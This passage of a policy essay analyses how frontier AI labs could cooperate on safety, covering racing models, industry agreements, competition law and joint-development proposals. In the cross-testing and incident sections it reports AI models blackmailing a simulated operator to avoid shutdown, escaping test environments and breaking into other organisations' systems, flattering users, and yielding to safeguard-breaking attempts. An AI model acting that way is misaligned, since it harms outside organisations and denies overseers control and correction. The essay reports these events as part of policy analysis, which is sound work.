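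A merger would also differ from Gan's two-lab case. When Gan reduces the number of labs from three to two, the third lab's chips disappear with it, and the remaining labs are equal. If two of the three labs merged instead, the merged lab would have twice as much computing power as its remaining rival. By Gan's formulas, if it still spent half of that computing power on capability, it would finish in a little over 14 months instead of 18. It might choose to go more slowly because it had only one, weaker rival, but we can't work out from the two-lab result how much more slowly.

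Gan also assumes that labs working at the same pace create the same total danger however many there are. If each lab instead adds its own danger, total risk rises with every lab from one to five, even though each lab's incentive to race stops growing after the third.

The case in the model closest to a joint development project is one where all labs publish their capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, because its research speeds up everyone equally, so the labs slow to the pace of the common rule. In the model of chipmakers' research, firms that shared everything but set their own budgets also did very little research. Doing less research was a loss for chipmaking, but it would be a gain for dangerous AI capabilities. The members of a joint project would all use the same AI model, so they would have little reason to race one another. Gan points out that the effect weakens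 if labs publish late or keep some research private, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals.

### When rivals hold back without a common rule

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and stick to it, but real labs can watch and respond to one another, which makes restraint easier to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Both are at risk whenever the leader gets ahead of a rising safety threshold, but they can avoid the risk by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

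Let the top speed of development be 1 and the speed of the threshold be g. A firm's profit grows at rate a as its own capability increases and falls at rate b as its rival's does. The outcome depends on h, a measure of the risk from racing:

| Risk from racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| h below (1 − g)(a − b) | Race |
| h between the two limits | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
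| h above (1 − g)a | Pacing can last, and permanent racing cannot |

The lower limit is the extra profit growth when both firms race, and the upper limit is close to what one firm gains from racing alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a is 2, b is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. With h at 0.9, pacing together is worth 16 percent more to each firm than racing together. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced from the start, so neither firm wants to pace alone.

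In this middle range, a consortium could do a lot of good with very little power, because it would only need to convince each firm that the other will pace and that both will race if either breaks the agreement. At lower levels of risk, a consortium run for its members' profits would choose to race. In this model, a disaster ends the firms' profits but doesn't harm them in any other way, so members could agree on a speed that is far too dangerous for everyone else.

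Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose each firm uses a new model internally for a fixed time before releasing it, and its rival can't see the model until then. A firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival finds out. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough. If the hazard is constant in the example above, reducing it from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the longest tolerable delay by about 85 percent. Firms that think the danger is moderate therefore need to see each other's work much sooner than firms that think it is severe. Evaluators inside each lab, such as those Anthropic has begun working with, could shorten the delay if they were free to tell other labs what they saw.

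Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, whereas in Gan's model more productive safety research makes labs race harder. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold is a speed limit, so raising it lets firms grow faster without any risk. Gan's labs have no safe speed, and safety research only makes each level of capability less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide if researchers can tell when a system is safe enough to build. With current testing methods, Gan's assumption is probably closer to the truth.

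### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival

Labs also have to decide when to release their systems. Choi and colleagues model two firms choosing between releasing an AI system immediately and testing it for one period first. Releasing it shows for certain whether it is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. A firm that releases first keeps more of the market.

Suppose a safe system earns 1 per period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1 in liability, and the test finds every fault. The chance that a system is unsafe is 55 percent, so an immediate release loses 0.10 on average. The two firms together would earn the most by waiting for the results. But if both systems turn out to be safe, a firm that releases first will later have 80 percent of the market instead of 50 percent. If the two systems always share the same faults, this advantage is worth 0.135, which is more than the 0.10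 loss, so both firms release immediately.

If their faults are unrelated, the advantage is worth only 0.06, because it is less likely that both systems are safe and the firms end up competing. Each firm would then wait if it expected the other to wait, but release immediately if it expected the other to release, since two firms that release together split the market and each loses only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. The firms could avoid it just by agreeing to wait.

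When tests are less reliable, firms may wait even when an immediate release would earn them more in total. Suppose the two systems share the same faults, 60 percent of such systems are unsafe, and testing finds three quarters of the unsafe ones. The first firm to release keeps 60 percent of the market. An immediate release loses 0.20 on average, but both firms learn from it and together earn 0.40 afterwards, for a net gain of 0.20. If both test and wait, they earn about 0.14 in total. But the firm that releases first bears the whole 0.20 loss and earns only 0.24 afterwards. That leaves it with 0.04, less than the 0.07 it would earn if both waited. Each firm therefore waits, hoping to learn from the other's release.

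Waiting reduces the firms' profits, but the public may benefit. Choi and colleagues find that when the possible harm is large enough and both periods matter equally, society does best if neither firm releases before testing. A consortium that shared the cost of going first would remove the firms' reason to wait, so an untested system would reach the public sooner.

With the right liability, a consortium of two firms maximising their joint profit would change its choice to the one that is best for society. Choi and colleagues calculate that a firm should pay the total harm divided by one plus the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit. If an unsafe system did harm worth 100 and consumers gained four times as much as the firm from a safe one, the firm should pay 20. This only works for harms that a company could pay for. The result also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system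 after one period, which is hard to believe of an AI that has escaped its makers' control.

### What happens when labs pool resources

Most of these models compare competing labs with labs that already agree. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) examines what happens when competing labs pool computing power, data and technical findings. Pooling makes each lab's project more valuable, so each lab wants to release its AI sooner, which leaves less time for safety research.

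Suppose the chance that an AI is still unsafe falls by about 10 percent for every month of safety research. That chance would be 9 percent after 24 months, but 17 percent if pooling resources brought the release forward to 18 months. Safety research would have to go a third faster to make up for the lost time. Kapelko proposes that an independent body arrange the cooperation, charge a fee equal to the extra danger the cooperation causes, and spend the money on safety research. But if that research also makes AI much more capable, the proposal fails, even if the body arranges more cooperation.

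Kapelko assumes that labs split the gains equally, which rules out the kind of dispute that delayed the A380's launch. Gan likewise assumes that a common rule requires no effort to negotiate and takes effect immediately. Some delay might be tolerable. In Gan's baseline, three quarters of the hazard comes in the last 3 of the 18 months, so a rule that took a year to agree could still take effect before most of the danger, but one that took 17 months would be nearly useless.

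None of the models includes a joint safety budget funded by members, so none can show free-riding on one. Labs in a consortium might race less but also cut their own safety research, hoping others would do it. The racing models cover the first effect and the research-spillover models cover the second, but none combines them. Members would also be tempted to break a common rule on speed. At the pace the rule sets, one more month of delay lowers the hazard by only 0.25 percent, far below the 8.3 percent reduction a racing lab would need to accept the delay.

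Gan leaves out labs the rule can't reach, such as those in other countries, but the formulas allow a rough estimate of their effect. Suppose two of the three labs followed the rule's pace and the third kept racing as before. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 40 percent, roughly half the improvement from a rule for all three. The third lab would finish about 51 months ahead of the others and have a 96 percent chance of winning the prize. Allowing for survival, delay and the prize, the two labs following the rule would each be about an eighth better off than in the original race, while the third would be more than four times better off.

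Each lab would therefore want the other two to form a consortium without it. A rule that took effect only when all three had joined would remove this temptation, but it would also let any one lab block the consortium.

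## What AI companies have agreed to do together

AI companies have agreed to warn one another about some dangers, to pay for a little outside research and to follow a common outline for controls and audits. Three of them also plan to set up a body that would write detailed safety standards. None of the agreements they have announced limits how fast they develop AI. Competition law probably explains part of this pattern, since it gives rivals much more freedom to share safety work than to slow down together.

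### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit funded by its members. A small staff runs workshops and writes reports, while the members keep nearly all their safety research in-house.

The Forum's members and several philanthropists also launched an AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with a little over $10 million for outside researchers. Sematech's 1991 budget came to about that much every 16 days. Each Sematech member owed a fixed share of its sales, but the AI companies set no such rule for the fund. The small total means that the members spend very little on safety together, though they may spend much more separately.

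In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in AI systems (such as a new way around a model's safeguards), attempts to misuse the systems, and worrying new capabilities. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't count the warnings or check whether a company acted on one.

Three of the members have since had similar accidents. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed that models had got out of their test environments. Nuclear operators founded their institute after the accident at Three Mile Island, which also involved a repeated mistake. The AI labs may have warned one another too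 late or too vaguely, or they may have given good warnings and still been unable to fix the problem in time.

The Frontier Model Forum's reports describe what developers do and leave each company to decide whether to copy it. For example, the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) explains that suitable safeguards depend on the model and how a company releases it. A company that lets people download a model can't use some of the protections available to one that runs the model on its own computers. The report also notes that safeguards can make a model less useful. This guidance helps developers who want to improve but puts no pressure on the others.

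### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards outside the models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

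Anthropic found that o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than its own models in most respects. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, and in simulated conversations they gave detailed help with making drugs and biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks. Models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a simulated operator to avoid being shut down, and nearly all of them showed some tendency to flatter users.

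OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some attempts to break their safeguards. On a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's models answered far more questions but also made more false statements.

That last result shows why rivals may find it hard to agree on a common test. Suppose one company's model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 5 wrong, while a rival's answers 90 and gets 30 wrong. The first model would do better on a test that counted only errors, but the second would do better on one that counted correct answers, with 60 to the first's 25.

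The exercise required few resources and gave each company an outside opinion on its models. The companies gave each other access to their models without having to reveal how they trained them. But the models were already on sale, so the tests came too late to stop a dangerous release, and neither company had promised to fix the problems the other found.

Rivalry also interfered with the cooperation. In early August, before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. The exception suggests that companies can keep cooperating on safety during a commercial dispute, though only for as long as both want to.

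### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Forum, did not sign.

Mascellino describes four layers of controls that the signatories should set up if they train and deploy frontier models:

| Layer | What it is for |
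|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Make sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems |
| Independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes any problems |

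The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law later, but creates no new legal requirements and sets no penalties.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Basu describes the accord as Washington's answer to a series of AI safety failures, one that leaves the industry to regulate itself. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as largely settled and said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

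The layers are sensible, and the second and fourth address a weakness. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings some months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. A board committee that received such warnings directly would be harder to ignore. But the committee would still consist of the company's own directors, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 showed how weak a board can be against its staff and investors.

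### Deadlines without penalties

The White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up on the accord. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. It also told the labs to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

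On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the companies must have internal safety teams and outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor article that calls the accord itself "nonbinding". The two descriptions can't both be legally right, and "nonbinding" seems more accurate because there is no known penalty.

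Companies have to hire auditors by the end of December, but the deadlines for control standards and board reviews fall in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The first auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should audit. This could be useful if the auditors help design the controls, but it could also let a company meet its December deadline by signing a contract for very little work.

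An audit's quality depends heavily on what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features that are normal in older industries, such as extensive use of a company's private information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The accord calls for an independent auditor but doesn't specify a level of assurance, so a company could probably comply with an audit close to the lowest level. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, who may worry about losing the contract.

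An earlier pledge gives some idea of what deadlines without penalties achieve. In May 2024, 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies by the next summit in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. METR, a non-profit evaluator, counted 12 companies with published policies in March 2025. That is much better than nothing, since some of them had never written such a policy before. But xAI missed its own later deadline for a final version by about three months and suffered no formal penalty. The accord's signatories are fewer and more closely watched, so they may well do better at publishing documents. A count of those documents cannot show whether the controls work.

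On 4 December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the companies that backed the Dumfries House Principles, an even looser set of promises that grew out of a meeting hosted by King Charles III. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design", and humans must stay in control, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, said at the launch that safety and security research needed about ten times as many people and resources, but the companies did not announce who would provide them.

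### The planned standards authority

In July 2026 Hassabis had already proposed something more substantial, an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted the industry to provide most of the funding, because the organisation would have to hire first-rate researchers and run large-scale tests. He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers.

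OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Its article *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun before Amodei published his September essay on slowing down. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) added that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body was still at the planning stage in early December.

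Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest list of proposed tasks. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting accidents, spell out how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and decide who is qualified to audit the labs. The accord's first auditors will probably start work before the system for qualifying auditors exists.

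The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, the central part of Hassabis's proposal. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some frontier models, but some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources. The group was considering possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached everyone on its list.

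Membership is also unsettled. The group did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, which anyone can download. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. The authority would write the tests for that capability, so three companies would have a large say in when their competitors have to meet the same standards.

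The companies first wanted the government involved, and the White House drafted an executive order to create a joint public-private regulator. 李 reports that the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new AI regulation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes the failure to a lack of support inside the administration. The two explanations are compatible. Zuckerberg and Huang then signed the accord, which may indicate that it requires little of them compared with the regulator they opposed.

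Without the government, the authority would be much less like FINRA. American law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker can't resign and carry on. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve its rules and can overturn its punishments. An AI lab could leave a voluntary authority whenever it disliked a ruling, and Stan notes that the plan did not set out any enforcement powers.

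Government backing would also protect the authority from legal challenges. Its members might agree not to rent computers to any lab that failed its tests. This could be a real penalty, since Google rents computing power to other AI companies, but it would also look like a boycott of a competitor. In 1941 the US Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers that had refused to supply shops selling copied designs. The guild argued that it was stopping a wrong, but the court objected that the guild had set itself up as a private government. A voluntary authority would therefore face more legal risk the more power it had.

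### What competition law allows

American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts always treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal, and weigh the harms and benefits of most others. EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts an agreement that improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place.

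| Form of cooperation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Probably lawful if companies leave out prices, release dates and training plans | Probably lawful on the same condition |
| Common safety tests | Probably lawful if other developers can take part | Probably lawful if participation is open and the tests are available to all |
| Joint safety research | Usually lawful | Usually lawful, but large rivals get no automatic exemption |
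| Agreed slowdown | High risk | High risk, with a possible defence |

Sharing safety findings is the easiest form of cooperation to justify under competition law. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that well-designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break that law, and a warning about a dangerous AI behaviour is quite similar. But a warning can also reveal a company's commercial plans. If a lab reports that its next model, due in March, can design a virus, rivals also learn the release date. In 2009 the EU's highest court held that a single meeting between competitors about their plans could be enough to break the law. An independent body could remove the date before passing on the warning.

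Common tests carry more risk, because they can shut a competitor out. American law limits the damages that standards organisations can owe, but only if they are open, balance the interests involved and let people appeal. An authority run by three labs without Meta might not qualify. Even for organisations that do, the limit doesn't cover the companies that take part.

Joint research has the clearest protection in the United States, under the 1993 law described in the first section. A venture that notifies the Justice Department and the FTC can also limit its liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. The EU automatically exempts joint research if the competitors' combined market share is 25% or less. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably exceed that in at least some markets, so they would have to justify a joint project themselves.

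### Can labs agree to slow down?

Labs would justify an agreed slowdown by arguing that competition makes them cut corners. The US Supreme Court rejected that kind of argument in 1978. A national society of engineers had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, because low bids might lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The court held that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Labs could try to distinguish their case by showing that a short pause led to better products, but the ruling would count against an agreement based mainly on the danger of racing.

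The EU's four tests leave more room for labs to cooperate. Everyone who uses AI would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, so labs could at least argue that consumers got their fair share of the benefit. They would find it harder to show that no less restrictive agreement would work, and they could be fined if they got this wrong, as the German carmakers were.

Chris Lehane, the OpenAI policy chief, who sees no need for an antitrust waiver, cited airlines as a precedent, Claims Journal reported. American airlines share a great deal of safety data, but they do so through a programme that includes the government's aviation regulator, which can also ground their planes.

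Felstead, whose 2025 paper on collaboration between frontier labs appears in the first section, is less confident. He argues that fear of prosecution may discourage even cooperation that would clearly help, and he examines reforms that would give labs a "safe harbour", meaning a defined set of activities for which they could not be punished. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), an article on EU law, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield also found that several proposed forms of cooperation on AI safety could raise competition concerns.

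Lehane and Felstead disagree less than they seem to, because they are discussing different kinds of coordination. Lehane was talking about current work on safety standards, which is probably lawful if the labs are careful, while Felstead is most concerned about a contract to pause. Amodei's comment that some coordination is legally difficult fits this distinction, since his plan includes limits on the rate of progress.

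The legal risk to the accord depends as much on who might sue as on what the law allows. A federal case looks unlikely for now, because the FTC's chairman is helping to run the White House task force. But state governments and private companies can also sue, and a later administration could take a different view of the agreement. A rival such as Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose chief executive has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel", might sue over a standard it could not meet.

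Congress could remove some of the legal doubt. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to take their data. Claims Journal reported in September that the sponsors' text had been added to the annual defence bill, but that any AI measure had little chance of passing by the end of the year. The bill would mostly protect cooperation that already carries the least legal risk, and it would not cover a slowdown.

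Labs have two other legal routes to a slower pace. American law protects companies that lobby together, even for a law that would restrict their competition, so labs can jointly ask Congress to impose a pause that antitrust law may stop them from agreeing on themselves. The president can also approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Both routes need a government that wants a slowdown, but Trump has called fears about AI a hoax.

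A lab can slow down on its own, and its rivals can separately decide to follow, as firms sometimes do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Labs would take much less legal risk by monitoring one another through outside evaluators' published findings than by exchanging training plans.

### Shutting out rivals and putting off laws

Cohere's Aidan Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to the three labs writing them. His concern is reasonable even if the labs mean well. If testing a model cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of it on testing, while one with $100 million would spend 5 percent. Large customers might soon refuse to buy untested models, which would make a voluntary standard effectively mandatory.

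The best reply is that the standards would cover only the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to build. The authority could also charge fees in proportion to sales and give smaller developers a vote. But open membership isn't enough. In 1980 American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a widely used safety code and vote to keep plastic pipe out of it. The proposal to allow plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. The maker of the plastic pipe won damages from one of the steel companies, and the Supreme Court let the jury's verdict stand, but the case took years. Limits on how many votes any one interest could hold would have protected the company better.

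Other critics think such bodies take the place of laws. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough, according to Stan, and in December he asked Congress for a separate AI regulator. Trump, by contrast, said at the accord's signing that AI companies should police themselves.

Supporters can answer that private standards and law often work together. The nuclear operators' institute was effective largely because a regulator backed it, and legislators who know little about AI could start from rules that the labs had already tried. Lehane said OpenAI would support bipartisan proposals on catastrophic risk, and the accord mentions possible legislation.

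That answer is convincing only if the government eventually acts. 李 reports that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. If the White House holds to that, any of the three could delay regulation by refusing to agree. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new bodies in response to public worry.

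## Proposals to build frontier AI jointly

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would each keep building their own models under their planned standards authority. Some researchers propose going further, with one project building frontier AI on behalf of many countries. Their proposals differ most on whether anyone else could keep building it, which largely determines whether a joint project would end the race or add another competitor.

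### Four designs

The strictest design, proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), is a highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power. Cloud providers could enforce the limit because they already track the size of their customers' runs. Export controls would keep advanced chips from states that refused to sign.

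MAGIC's staff would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and look for designs that people can understand and keep within firm limits. They would move on to stronger models only after proving the weaker ones safe, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. This starting point is now out of date because companies have since trained far stronger models, which would stay in use under a ban on new training runs.

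The proposed European "CERN for AI" is named after the physics laboratory near Geneva. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public institution that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. EU countries would found it with close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It would place no restrictions on private labs.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would found it with Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to do the work. Members would agree not to train other frontier models without the project's approval. Forethought presents the plan as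 a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to companies but letting investors and governments worldwide buy shares in them. Each company's home government would set safety rules and promise not to seize the company. The model allows for one such company or several, and Bostrom takes no position on which is better.

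| | MAGIC | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs | European states, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | US and eight allies, then other states and large companies | Anyone who buys shares |
| Other frontier developers | Banned worldwide | Carry on | Banned in member states unless approved | Carry on, or merge into one company |
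| Funding | Member states | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly public | Members, who share the profits | Private and state investors |
| Voting | No rule given | Partly by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | By shares, with two-thirds for major decisions | By shares, possibly in several classes |
| Access to results | All members share the benefits | Open at first, restricted for dangerous models | Members, and limited access for outsiders who stop frontier training | Customers, with profits for shareholders |
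| Power to halt | The project itself | Members' board, which approves scaling up | Majority vote, plus kill switches for founders | The company or its host government |

A company can be widely owned but controlled by a few people. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If the public held 900 million of the lowest class and the founders held 1 million of the highest, the founders would own about 0.1 percent of the shares and cast 53 percent of the votes. Anthropic's founders already control most votes through a single share, so its stock market listing moved it closer to Bostrom's model of ownership without giving new investors much say.

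### What happened to Intelsat

Intelsat's members built a global satellite network within about five years of signing their first agreements. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces the project to April 1961, when President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. A global satellite network was one of their answers. In August 1962 Congress created a company, Comsat, to set up the network with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Comsat ran the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. The first satellite was launched in April 1965, and the network reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

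Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1 percent. The US share could never fall below 50.5 percent, so it could block any decision. But 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percent of the votes beyond the US share. For budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so with their support the United States could eventually overrule all of Europe on those matters.

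In practice, Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously, as ITER's did. But at Intelsat, a member holding out for concessions knew that the others could outvote it on many questions after two months. An AI consortium could set a similar deadline for approving its safety budget.

The United States got favourable terms in Intelsat in 1964 by promising to renegotiate them later. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, took management away from Comsat and gave members a procedure for setting up separate satellite systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. It faced competition from regional networks in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

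Intelsat's dominant member gave up control on roughly the terms it had promised. This is more encouraging than the record of Airbus, whose owners took 12 years after their merger to remove the general vetoes. But by 1973 Intelsat had already chosen its type of satellite and built its network. Forethought's draft treaty for an AI project would put off permanent arrangements until as late as five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. The interim terms, which favour the United States, would therefore apply during the most dangerous years.

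Intelsat also had advantages that an AI project would lack. The United States was far ahead in satellites and had the only rockets its allies could use, so they had little choice but to accept its terms. In AI, the Netherlands makes machines that chip factories need, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. With that leverage, allies could get better terms, but the talks might take longer.

Armed forces kept separate satellite systems without harming Intelsat, but a member of a joint AI project that kept a separate military AI programme could restart the race the project was supposed to end. Intelsat's history also provides little evidence about safety, since a failed satellite cost its owners money but endangered hardly anyone.

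### Five members vote on a stronger model

Suppose five members hold 52, 20, 15, 8 and 5 percent of the votes, and training a stronger model requires two-thirds. The largest member can block a training run alone, because the others have only 48 percent. To go ahead, it needs either the second member, for a total of 72 percent, or the third, for a total of 67. With only the two smallest members, it would have 65 percent, which is too little. The members with 8 and 5 percent can therefore never change the result, even if they pay 13 percent of the costs.

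The first section's example of honest reviewers gives a rough idea of how well different rules would work. In that example, each member independently supports a justified proposal 80 percent of the time and an unjustified one 30 percent of the time.

| Votes needed | Justified proposal passes | Unjustified proposal passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (the largest member decides alone) | 80% | 30% |
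| Two-thirds | 77% | 15% |
| Unanimity | 33% | 0.2% |
| Any one member | 99.97% | 83% |

The two-thirds rule looks good for training runs. Compared with a simple majority, it halves the chance of approving a reckless run and blocks few additional sound ones. Unanimity is much safer still, but it would also block most sound runs.

A two-thirds rule for halting a run is worse than these figures suggest, because the largest member could block any halt and probably has the most money at stake. Which side has to win the vote therefore matters a great deal, since a deadlock lets the run continue unless it needs fresh approval at each stage.

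Members could instead agree that any of them may halt training but none may block safety spending. The treaty would set the safety budget in advance. If the joint project spent $100 billion a year and reserved a tenth for safety, the five members would owe $5.2 billion, $2 billion, $1.5 billion, $0.8 billion and $0.5 billion. A member could not refuse to pay its share because it disliked a particular safety project.

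This rule would stop nearly every dangerous run, but a safe run would also have an 83 percent chance of being halted. A member could also halt training to extract a favour, as the German side held up the A380 to win work for Hamburg. One remedy would be to let any member stop a run for a month but require a second member's support to extend the halt. By the same arithmetic, 99 percent of justified halts would last beyond the month, while a safe run's chance of being halted for that long would fall to 47 percent.

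Forethought's plan also gives the United States 52 percent. The other eight founders would share 15 percent, countries that agreed to stop frontier training would share 10 percent, and new members could buy the remaining 23 percent. The nine founders would hold 67 percent, just over two-thirds, so if every other country voted against them, all nine would have to agree to reach a two-thirds majority.

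However, companies could buy some of the 23 percent, and their shares would carry no votes. If companies bought all of it and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to pass a two-thirds vote alone. As a second safeguard, the main proposal also requires two-thirds of the founders to approve major decisions, but the draft treaty does not include this condition.

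The draft's list of major decisions covers deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not training one. Members would have to agree by a two-thirds vote on a policy for scaling up safely, and that policy could limit training. Unless it did, the United States alone could approve training a more powerful model.

### Would the race end?

MAGIC would end the race if every country capable of building frontier AI joined and obeyed the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss whether this is politically possible. They suggest starting with national bans in the United States and a few other countries, but in the meantime any state outside the ban could catch up. A limit on computing power would also weaken as developers learned to train strong models with fewer chips, so MAGIC would have to keep lowering it.

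Under Forethought's plan, non-member countries that stopped training frontier models would get a share of the profits, limited access to the project's AI and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Those that refused would lose all AI-related trade with members. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make it easier for China to join.

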